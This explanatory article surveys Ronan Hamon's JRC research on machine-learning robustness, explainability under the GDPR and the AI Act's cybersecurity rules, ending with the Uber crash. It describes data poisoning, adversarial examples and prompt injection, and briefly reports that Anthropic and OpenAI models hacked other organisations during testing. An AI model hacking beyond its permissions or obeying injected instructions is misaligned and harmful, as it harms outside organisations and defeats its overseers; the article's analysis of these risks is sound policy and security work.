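# Ronan Hamon on robustness, explainability and technical standards for the EU AI Act

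## Who is Ronan Hamon, and what did his 2020 report recommend?

Ronan Hamon is a researcher at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, who works on the robustness, security and explainability of artificial intelligence. Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when inputs or conditions change. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for what the system does. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements that touch on both. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) surveyed the weaknesses of machine learning and made four recommendations to policymakers, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act. Almost all of Hamon's work has several authors, and JRC reports carry a notice that they do not state Commission policy.

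### From bicycle networks to AI security

Hamon earned an engineering degree in applied mathematics at INSA Toulouse in 2012 and a doctorate in physics at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon in 2015, according to an undated biography from the International Digital Security Forum (IDSF). His thesis, *Analyse de réseaux temporels par des méthodes de traitement du signal* (2015), was about Vélo'v, Lyon's bicycle-sharing system. Pierre Borgnat, who supervised it with Patrick Flandrin and Céline Robardet, says on his professional page that it won a prize for the best thesis on managing transport infrastructure. Hamon then worked on computer vision, audio processing and underwater acoustics at Aix-Marseille University and at CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia. The IDSF biography lists his current post as scientific project officer at the JRC's site in Ispra, Italy, and the automatic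 index *Ronan Hamon* lists publications up to 2024.

Hamon's doctoral work treated networks as signals so that they could be analysed with the tools engineers use on sound. *From graphs to signals and back* (Hamon, Borgnat and colleagues, 2015) built on a method that sets the distance between two points in a network to 1 if they are linked, and to $w$, slightly above 1, if they are not. A standard technique places the points in space so that these distances hold. The values of each coordinate, taken point by point, form a signal. A ring-shaped network produces regular waves, a network divided into communities produces plateaus, and a random network produces noise. Hamon and his colleagues showed that the placement always exists for $n$ points if $w \le \sqrt{n/(n-2)}$. They also found a way to reconstruct the network from its signals, which let them clean up a network by filtering its signals.

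In *Duality between Temporal Networks and Signals*, Hamon, Borgnat and colleagues (2015) converted a changing network into signals at each moment and used a method from audio analysis to extract its recurring patterns. They tried this on face-to-face contacts between children in a primary school. *Tracking of a dynamic graph using a signal theory approach* reports that the signals from the Vélo'v data showed the weekly cycle of rentals.

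### The JRC and the law it advises on

Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026) describe the JRC as the Commission's in-house research centre, which provides "independent, evidence-based science for policy". Its researchers supply evidence to the officials who draft laws.

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. These include safety parts of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs and inform deployers, the organisations that will use it. The system must also allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before it goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, in which either the provider or an outside body checks that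 it meets these requirements.

These duties apply to the AI system, meaning the whole product, rather than to the trained model inside it. Under Recital 97 of the Act, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. Hamon and his co-authors similarly wrote in 2020 that a model sits within a more traditional program, and that careless integration can threaten the security of the whole.

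The duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *AI Act Omnibus* (2026), a conference notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 to extend the deadlines. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Three levels of transparency

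The JRC's catalogue dates the report 13 January 2020. It grew out of a chapter on cybersecurity in an earlier JRC volume on AI. It covers only machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

Hamon and colleagues divide transparency into three levels. At the first, implementation, an outsider can see how the model turns an input into an output, including the individual weights and thresholds. Open-source models generally meet this level. At the second, specifications, an outsider also has enough detail about everything that led to the model, including its task, training data, training procedure and measured performance, to rebuild it. Research papers usually include some of this information. At the third, interpretability, people understand why the model produces a given output and have evidence that it follows its specifications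 and respects human values such as fairness. AI systems in 2020 generally did not reach this level.

A system can have one level without another. For example, a bank could publish every weight of a large neural network without helping a rejected borrower understand the decision.

When people can't understand a model directly, engineers can use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Many of these methods query the model repeatedly and fit a simpler, understandable model to its outputs. Hamon and colleagues warned that these methods are also statistical and can be wrong. The alternative is to build an understandable model from the start, but they noted that there was much debate about whether such a model can always be as accurate as people want.

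They use a scholarship decision to illustrate counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In the example, a university allocates scholarships automatically based on the previous year's marks and turns down a student whose average is 12.6. The system returns three conditions, any one of which would have secured the scholarship. The first is an average above 14.

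The student learns from that first condition that the shortfall was a little over 1.4 marks, and can check whether the university has the right average on file. But the condition does not show why the threshold is 14, or how the system weighs the academic standard of the applicant's class, which it also takes into account. A student who thinks this adjustment is unfair would need a different kind of explanation to challenge it.

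### How models fail, and what the remedies leave open

Hamon and his co-authors distinguish two reliability problems, poor performance and vulnerability. A model performs poorly if it cannot do its task in conditions that people would consider normal. A vulnerable model does the task well but malfunctions in specific conditions, which may arise by accident or be created by an attacker. So a high score on ordinary test data is evidence that a model performs well, but rather little evidence that it isn't vulnerable.

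Performance alone is hard to measure. For example, a system that looks for tumours in medical images computes a probability and reports a tumour when that probability passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed tumours but more false alarms, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. Hamon and colleagues add that developers should validate a model on data from another time and place, because the model may have memorised its examples, or the examples may have included only obvious cases.

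They list three vulnerabilities that come with machine learning:

- **Data poisoning** is the corruption of a model's training data so that it learns the wrong behaviour. The risk grows when developers keep retraining a model on fresh data, or reuse one that a third party trained.
- **Adversarial examples** are inputs that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. The report shows a photograph of a school bus that a standard image classifier recognises, and next to it a nearly identical version that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.
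- **Model flaws** are weaknesses in the mathematics of learning itself, for instance an architecture that is known to react badly to noise.

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because attacks that work on one model often carry over to another.

Researchers had proposed remedies for all of these problems, but Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that they were incomplete. Developers can clean the training data using hand-written rules or a second AI system as a filter, but in very important cases a person may have to check it. They can also train the model to resist known adversarial examples, though this leads to a race between attackers and defenders, as in cybersecurity. A defence called distillation made models less sensitive to such inputs until other researchers defeated it. An improved version then resisted those attacks, and Hamon and colleagues expected the cycle to continue.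 Building in security from the start also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Wider testing helps find cases a single dataset misses. The report's example is ImageNet-C, a collection of ordinary photographs with simulated snow, fog, blur and sensor noise. A collection like this can only contain the disturbances its makers thought of.

Formal verification aims higher, at a mathematical proof. Ideally one would prove that the model never gives a wrong answer. That is usually impossible, because the range of possible inputs is infinite and nobody can describe it completely (there is no formal specification of a malicious file, for example, against which to check a virus scanner). Researchers settle for a local property. For a known input $x$, they try to prove that

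$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within a distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x,$$

where $f$ is the model's answer and $\varepsilon$ is small. The proof covers the surroundings of the examples at hand and no others. It also shows only that the answer stays the same, which is little comfort if the answer at $x$ was wrong. In 2020 the available methods could not cope with large networks.

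Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Outlook Report*, another JRC publication, still list data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the security problems of generative AI. They also list prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads.

### Four recommendations, set beside the AI Act

Because no technique could guarantee how a model would behave, Hamon and colleagues recommended procedures: impact assessments, standard robustness tests, published good practice on known vulnerabilities, and explainability by design. The adopted AI Act includes something similar to each, but seldom in the form they suggested.

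Hamon and colleagues modelled the **impact assessment** on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. They wanted to extend the idea to any automated system that could harm people's interests or rights, whether or not it handled personal data. They also recommended that a human supervise and take the final decision where no safe technical solution existed for a critical use.

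The Act splits this task in two. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. Article 27 requires a separate assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, but only from some deployers, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This assessment explicitly builds on the DPIA, so deployers need not repeat what they have already covered there. Its scope is narrower than Hamon and his co-authors had in mind. Their example of a system that should be assessed was a machine that moves through public space using computer vision, and the Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate vehicle-approval law.

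The report recommended **standard robustness tests** to establish the range of conditions in which a model works, given its training data, type and context of use. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, and Article 9 requires providers to test them against measures fixed in advance. The Act relies on technical standards for the test methods, which neither article specifies.

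The authors also raised a problem with testing systems that keep learning. After a few updates, such a system may behave quite differently from the version that passed, so they asked whether its certificate should expire. Under Article 44 of the Act, certificates expire after at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and renewal requires a reassessment. Article 43 also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

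This only partly answers their question. The time limits are the same whether or not a system learns. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a learning system can change a good deal within its declared bounds without another check. Only outside bodies issue certificates, and for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, so there is no certificate to expire.

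The **published good practice** Hamon and colleagues had in mind was a catalogue of known weaknesses, attack techniques and fixes, like the one the American non-profit MITRE maintains for ordinary cyberattacks. They wanted it because people who build machine learning models mostly come from statistics and mathematical modelling, and often do not know standard security procedure. The Act does not create such a catalogue, but Article 15 requires providers to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, which are the same three headings the report uses.

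**Explainability by design** means that developers plan from the outset for the explanations that users or regulators will need, especially when a system may affect fundamental rights. Article 13 also applies at the design stage, requiring providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. This helps a bank that uses a scoring system, but a rejected borrower has to rely on Article 86 of the Act or data protection law. Hamon and colleagues had pointed out that end users, engineers and certification bodies each need different explanations, and that an output a specialist can interpret may still not count as an explanation in law.

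They overstate one of their arguments for this recommendation, writing that a sound explanation guarantees that the correlations a model finds are causal and not spurious. An explanation can show which features a model relied on, and that may well expose a spurious one, but it cannot establish that the remaining features cause anything. Their own warning about errors in explanation methods is another reason to doubt this guarantee.

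The similarities between the report and the Act do not show that the report influenced the Act, because the Act's drafters had access to the same sources. The report drew on the General Data Protection Regulation and on the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, which already listed technical robustness and transparency among their requirements. Some readers in 2020 did take the report as a sign of future regulation, including the construction-equipment trade association CECE, which headed its notice *European Commission's technical report hints on the future regulatory framework of AI*.

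### Two forecasts from 2020

In passing, Hamon and colleagues wrote that AI researchers agreed that human-level intelligence was unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. They also expected that the algorithms of the day would probably free resources for complex tasks rather than replace human operators in the foreseeable future. Researchers now have no such agreement about human-level intelligence, and the heads of several leading AI companies talk of it arriving within years.

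The picture of AI as an operator's assistant is also out of date. Abendroth Dias and colleagues treat agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, as an emerging trend. In the foreword to their report, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for research, writes of production tasks in manufacturing becoming fully autonomous. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had hacked another company.

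The same part of the 2020 report warned that AI could do harm wherever a system had autonomy without appropriate safeguards to monitor it, whatever the model's specifications. This warning did not depend on human-level intelligence, and it has held up better than the forecasts. The incidents of July 2026 look much like what the report described. The same Fortune article reported that the EU was expanding its AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act.

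## Can complex AI systems give the explanations EU data protection law requires?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people rights when a computer makes an important decision about them. In two papers, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, including the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Paul De Hert, examined whether organisations that use complex machine learning can honour those rights. *Impossible Explanations?* (2021), a conference paper, covered a medical case. *Bridging the gap between AI and explainability in the GDPR* (2022) added a credit scoring case and proposed what to do when an explanation falls short.

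Hamon and his co-authors concluded that explanations of complex models might not be good enough to protect people. The EU's highest court has since set a standard that looks easier to meet than the one they had in mind, but legal experts who tested current explanation methods mostly found them inadequate.

### What the GDPR gives a data subject

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whom personal data describe, and the controller is the organisation that decides how to use the data. Articles 13 to 15 require a controller that makes automated decisions to tell data subjects so and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, and Article 15 lets the data subject ask for this information later.

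Article 22 covers decisions that a computer takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions unless the decisions are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

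Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards, but Article 22 does not mention one. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi made the best-known case against a right to explanation in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). Legislators had considered including this right in the binding text but kept it only in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, so the information they require can only concern how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors interpreted it the same way.

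In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell still held that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. But they recommended counterfactual explanations, like the one in the scholarship example, because these can help people act without anyone having to explain the model's inner workings.

Supporters of a right to explanation base it on the right to contest a decision. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The explanation dialogues* that a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing how and why the controller reached it, so Article 22 must require some explanation even though it does not mention one. Malgieri defended a similar view in 2017. France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to explanation into national law.

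Hamon and colleagues adopted other scholars' proposal that the type of explanation required depends on the decision's risk. A general explanation of the system may be enough for low-risk decisions, and an explanation for groups of people may be enough for medium-risk ones. High-risk decisions may require an explanation of the individual decision. They treated both of their cases as high-risk.

### A chest X-ray and a loan

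In the medical case, a patient with COVID-19 symptoms arrives at an emergency ward during a severe outbreak. Blood tests point to an infection. No doctor will be free for several hours, but the patient can choose to let an automated system make the diagnosis from a chest X-ray. The diagnosis would affect the patient's access to care and might mean quarantine, so the authors considered it a decision under Article 22.

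They used ResNet-50, a deep neural network for images, which returns the probability that the patient has COVID-19. It reached 99% accuracy on images it had not been trained on, but its sensitivity was only 85%, so it missed 15 of every 100 infected patients. Both figures can be true only if infected patients made up at most about 7% of the test images (0.01 divided by 0.15). That share would probably be much higher in an emergency ward during an outbreak, and the accuracy lower.

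The 2021 paper presented several layers of explanation for this system, from a general description before the decision to a counterfactual afterwards. For image models, developers also often use maps that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. These explanations are of little use to the patient. A rejected scholarship applicant can understand a required average of 14, but a counterfactual for an X-ray is another X-ray, which is harder for a patient to interpret. A map may show that the model relied on the lower left lung without showing what in that region suggested COVID-19.

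The credit case is much simpler. The data form a table with a row for each applicant and fixed columns for details such as employment and financial history. The models were basic, such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. An engineer can read each feature's influence from the weights.

For models that are harder to read, Hamon and colleagues describe SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features:

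$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Here $f(x)$ is the applicant's risk score, $\phi_0$ is the model's average output on the training data, and $\phi_i$ is the amount SHAP assigns to feature $i$. Suppose the average score is 0.30 and an applicant gets 0.62. SHAP might assign +0.20 to missed payments, +0.15 to the length of the loan and −0.03 to savings. A bank could use this list to justify its decision if the applicant contests it. The list doesn't show whether long loans make people default, or whether it is fair to count them against an applicant.

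### Why an explanation may not protect people

The authors' argument has four steps:

1. Machine learning models find correlations. In complex models, and deep learning especially, nobody can draw a clear causal link between the input data and the decision.
2. Many people think that a satisfactory, fair and transparent explanation has to show such a link.
3. Explanations of complex models may therefore be unsatisfactory. Even the simple credit models have this limitation to some degree, and for the X-ray system a generally legible explanation may be impossible.
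4. The safeguards in Article 22(3) depend on understanding, because a human reviewer cannot properly check a decision, nor a data subject contest it, without knowing the reasons. An explanation may therefore be an inadequate safeguard.

They add that even a good explanation can fail if the person lacks the time, attention or technical background to use it. They also expected the problem to grow, because data, models and training techniques were becoming more complex and explanation methods add further complexity.

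A strict reading of the GDPR would then prohibit advanced decision-making systems because nobody can explain them. The alternative would be to tolerate systems that breach the law's transparency duties. Hamon and colleagues looked for a third option, in which explanation is one of several tools.

One of these tools is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the 2020 report had already taken as a model. The controller describes the system and its logic, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, analyses the risks to people and plans how to reduce them. It also seeks the views of the people affected. Hamon and his co-authors wanted controllers to publish at least parts of the assessment.

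The other main tool is a justification test based on the GDPR's general principles in Article 5, which include lawfulness, fairness, accuracy and data minimisation. The controller would have to show that its use of the system is acceptable under these principles, even if it cannot fully explain each output. For example, a system that saves lives might justify some loss of legibility, and good robustness tests would count in its favour. Hamon and his co-authors also noted that full technical transparency can help attackers, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

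A hospital could check many of the risks in the X-ray case without opening the model. It could look for under-represented groups in the training images, and later compare the system's diagnoses with confirmed infections. Suppose it found that the system missed 10 of 100 infected patients in one ethnic group and 30 of 100 in another. A doctor could then review the second group's X-rays, even if the hospital didn't know why the network missed more infections in that group. The hospital would need to collect additional sensitive data to make this comparison, a criticism the authors acknowledge.

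### How well the argument holds up

The claim that a good explanation needs a causal link is the weakest step, partly because it can mean two things. The link may be one inside the model. A trained model is normally a fixed calculation, so anyone who can change an input and rerun the model can see whether that input affects the output. Such links can be found even in the X-ray network, but there are far too many for a person to take in.

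Or it may refer to a causal link in the world, such as longer loans causing defaults. Neither logistic regression nor a deep network establishes such a link. If the law required proof of one, nearly all statistical decision-making would be illegal, however simple the model.

EU data protection law probably never required causal explanations. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require meaningful information, and Hamon and colleagues accept that this need not be a full explanation of the system. Without a causal requirement, the remaining problem is making the information understandable, which is a serious problem for systems that analyse X-rays and a much milder one for systems that assess loan applications.

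The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than choose between banning opaque systems and tolerating them. She reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, the opaque model would be unnecessary. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) describes the view she opposes, that large models tend to perform best but are hard to understand because they have many learned parameters. Rudin says that simple models often do about as well on tabular data with meaningful features. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* goes further, arguing that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to use for overturning unfair decisions and that a right to explanation is feasible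 only with interpretable models.

This objection is strong in the credit case. A bank that loses little accuracy by using logistic regression has no good reason to use an opaque model. The objection is weaker for medical images, where deep networks brought much of the progress, although Rudin and others have built models that classify images by comparing them with typical examples.

Relying on impact assessments also poses a practical problem, because they describe risks to groups, while a rejected borrower wants to know about one decision. She may read that the bank found no bias against people of her age and still not know that it has the wrong income on file. The controller writes the assessment, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the result. Publication might help a consumer group prove a pattern of unfair treatment, but impact assessments, which the authors offered as a complement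 to explanations, cannot replace an answer to the individual.

Economists and lawyers who work on credit have looked for other ways to help borrowers. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) write in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that machine learning makes disclosure duties less meaningful in practice. Franke (2025) suggests treating explanations as a public good and creating an institution to mediate between consumers and scoring companies. This institution could have the expertise that individual borrowers lack.

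### The law since 2022

The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled twice on credit scoring. In 2023 it considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders (case C-634/21). According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. An agency can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by arguing that the lender makes the final decision.

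The Court left open how much the data subject may learn about the score. It answered that question in 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The data subject can demand an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* interprets as a right to specific and comprehensible explanations.

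The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A controller that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

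On balance the ruling weakens the paper's argument. The Court based the right on Article 15, so it is now hard to argue that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of individual decisions. But the explanation only has to be good enough for the person affected to understand and challenge the decision. The Court did not ask for a causal account, so a bank can probably meet that standard.

The ruling also supports the paper in part. An explanation of the principles "actually applied" has to describe the system accurately, so a post-hoc approximation that misdescribes the model should not be enough. That remains a real obstacle for the X-ray network. A controller also cannot now offer a good impact assessment in place of an individual explanation, so the paper's third way can only complement such explanations, as it was intended to.

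Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human formally makes the decision based on an AI system's output. A person significantly affected by the decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, but not AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for the listed high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the right's practical force before then is uncertain.

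Article 22 may change. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR along with other digital laws. The proposal would turn Article 22 from a right with exceptions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make solely automated decisions. It would also let controllers rely on a contract to justify such decisions even if a human could have made them.

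The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the GDPR changes on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the Parliament were still to come, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik still described the changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

### What legal experts made of the explanations

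A month before the 2025 ruling, State and colleagues published a study of how legal experts assessed existing methods. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants answered the questionnaire in the role of legal adviser to an imaginary bank.

The bank used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to calculate a risk score. State and colleagues trained it on real credit data from southern Germany, and it reached an accuracy of 81.5%. Each expert saw explanations for two rejected customers, one the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misclassified. They all saw the global version of SHAP, which describes the model as a whole, and two of three methods that explain individual decisions.

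| Method and number of experts | What it shows | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (9) | Which features matter most across all customers | No | No |
| Local SHAP (8) | How much each feature moved this customer's score | Evenly split | Mostly no |
| DiCE (6) | Similar cases in which the model would have approved the loan | Yes, by a small majority | No |
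| LORE (4) | A rule behind the refusal and a rule that would have led to approval | No or undecided | Opinions varied |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and they gave much the same answers for both customers. One thought a DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help assess the risk of discrimination. In the interviews, participants asked for plain text alongside the charts and suggested combining general information with details of the individual case. Some also wanted the bank to justify the decision, which is close to what Hamon and colleagues hoped their test under Article 5 would produce.

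Nine participants are too few for the differences between methods to mean much, and only four of them saw LORE. They were also legal specialists rather than bank customers, who would probably have struggled more. Still, credit scoring is the easier of Hamon and colleagues' two cases, so the results support their worry about legibility. The results give less support to the idea that the explanations are impossible, because many complaints concerned confusing charts and missing context, which a developer can fix. DiCE, the method closest to what the Court later suggested might suffice, also did best on the question of contesting a decision.

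## What does it take to secure a high-risk AI system?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nobody knows how to make a complex model fully resistant to manipulation, so a provider cannot comply just by improving the model. In a 2023 JRC report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues argued that providers can often still comply by putting other protections around the model, but warned that this will not work for every system.

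### Three duties in one article

Accuracy is the simplest of the three. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A hospital can then compare two triage systems before buying one, if both providers chose the same metrics.

In the fourth paragraph, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can achieve it with measures such as backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

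The fifth paragraph covers cybersecurity. It requires systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The paragraph lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, model flaws and confidentiality attacks, which extract information from a model.

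The Act separates accidents from attacks, which Hamon and his co-authors had treated together as robustness in 2020. Snow on a stop sign is a robustness problem, while a sign that somebody has altered to mislead cars is a cybersecurity problem. The model may misread both signs for the same reason, but the provider needs different evidence for each problem. Reading 99% of snowy signs correctly is a useful result because snow falls at random, but it is weak evidence of security against an attacker, who will look for the other 1%.

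The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general, overlaps with this duty. A high-risk AI product that meets that law's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 (the text is in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems*). The provider must still show accuracy and robustness separately.

### Why the duty falls on the whole system

Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but their main point also applies to the final Act. The duties for high-risk AI apply to whole systems, so the cybersecurity requirement applies to the model only indirectly. A recital of the final Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports this reading. According to the recital, attackers may exploit the ordinary IT infrastructure as well as the training data or the model, and providers should take that infrastructure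 into account.

A provider may comply even with an imperfect model, but it fails to comply if an intruder can log in to the server and replace the model, however good the model is.

The report's other principles follow from this one. The provider starts with a security risk assessment based on the system's design and uses it to choose protective measures. These should combine proven cybersecurity practice, such as access control, with controls specific to AI, and the provider must maintain them as the system and the attacks change. Junklewitz and colleagues accept that methods for securing models have limits. They consider compliance possible if measures elsewhere reduce the risks effectively, but say it may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

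Some evidence suggests that engineers already think in terms of systems. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) summarises a JRC workshop at which the security researcher Kathrin Grosse presented interviews with 15 machine learning practitioners from start-ups. The practitioners reasoned about a whole workflow, and sometimes the surrounding system, rather than a single model. They also did not distinguish attacks on machine learning from other security problems, which suggests that they might overlook the controls specific to AI.

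Hamon, Junklewitz, Soler Garrido and Sanchez returned to the subject in *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (2024).

### An example: river water

Suppose a water company builds a model to decide when river water is too polluted to enter its treatment plant. The Act treats AI safety components in the water supply as high-risk. The model recognises pollution from the pattern of readings across eight sensors. Its developers know that small, coordinated changes to several of them can make the model classify polluted water as clean. Extra training has reduced this weakness but not removed it.

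The risk assessment considers who could exploit the weakness, how, and with what result. An attacker would have to change the readings on their way to the plant, which is difficult, but a successful attack could make thousands of people ill. So the company cannot accept the weakness.

It therefore sets up the plant to reject readings from unknown devices and keeps the sensors off the internet. It also sets fixed limits for the most dangerous substances, and exceeding one closes the inlet regardless of the model's output. When the model's output conflicts with the limits, an operator receives an alarm and can take over.

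Now suppose that an attacker gets into the sensor network anyway. Each manipulated set of readings fools the model 40% of the time, and the fixed limits miss 5% of those cases. A single attempt then succeeds with probability $0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n.$$

That is 64% after 50 attempts, but only about 6% after three. The company therefore needs to use the second check, investigate alarms quickly and cut off the attacker, none of which changes the model.

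This calculation assumes that the second check does not share the model's weakness. Suppose the plant must also detect a pollutant that no fixed limit can catch, because it shows up only as a pattern the model has learned. The company could add a second model, but if it trains both on the same data, the same manipulation may fool both. An attacker's chance of success per attempt could then rise back towards 40%. A laboratory test would be independent, but it takes a day.

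At this point the controls around the model are no longer enough, and the company could not lawfully put the system into service as it stands. It could hold the water back until the laboratory result arrives, which would defeat the purpose of the model, or it could stop using AI for this pollutant.

### What the wording leaves open

The company would also struggle to work out how much security Article 15 requires. The Act does not define robustness or cybersecurity, and the article's standard varies from paragraph to paragraph. Systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while cybersecurity measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Read literally, the article requires providers to do more about accidents than about attacks, which legislators are unlikely to have intended.

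Another difficulty is that machine learning researchers mostly measure the robustness of models, while the Act regulates systems. The second paragraph of the Act's *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A customer who persuades a company's chatbot to ignore its rules has permission to use the chatbot, so the cybersecurity paragraph may not cover this, the most common way of misusing a chatbot.

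The JRC report largely resolves the mismatch between models and systems. Under its interpretation, a model's benchmark score is one piece of evidence in the risk assessment and does not by itself determine whether the system complies. The report also partly clarifies what "appropriate" means by tying the protection a system needs to the risks the provider has found.

But a risk assessment cannot determine how much remaining risk the law allows. The water company may consider a 6% chance of a successful attack acceptable, but the authority may not. The report could not address the phrase "as resilient as possible" because it entered the text after the 2021 proposal. The report's principles also do not settle the position of authorised users. Technical standards may resolve some of these questions, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the cybersecurity standard for AI systems as a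 draft.

### How a perception failure became a fatal crash

Automated driving is a harder case than the water plant, because there is no time to wait for a laboratory. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

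The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

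The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator was supposed to step in, but she had been looking at her phone.

According to slides by the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic, which Kriston and colleagues reproduce, Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision avoidance system. The NTSB attributed the company's poor risk management to its inadequate safety culture.

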